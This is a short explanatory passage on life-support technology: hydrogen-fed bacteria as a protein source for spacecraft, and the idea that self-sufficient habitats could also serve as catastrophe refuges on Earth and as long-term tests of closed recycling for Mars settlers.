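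Bacteria that feed on hydrogen could supply protein. *Power-to-food* (García Martínez, Lazouski and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 ways of making food from carbon dioxide and found that these bacteria convert more than 10% of the energy into food and could compete on price with egg or whey powder. The Finnish company Solar Foods is adapting its own version for spacecraft and expects a 40-litre reactor to meet the protein needs of four astronauts, according to ROOM (2023).

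Life-support research could help people survive a catastrophe even if nobody left Earth. Sandberg suggests that self-sufficient habitats may be easier to justify for space, but would make excellent refuges on Earth once they existed. A commenter on *Help us make civilizational refuges happen*, an online appeal, wants to hire spaceflight engineers to design bunkers, and to attract staff with the prospect of one day building underground cities on Mars.

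Shelters could in turn help future Mars settlers. The experiments in sealed buildings never tested whether people can keep a recycling system running without spare parts from outside. Crews living in a shelter for years could test this, and could leave if the system failed.
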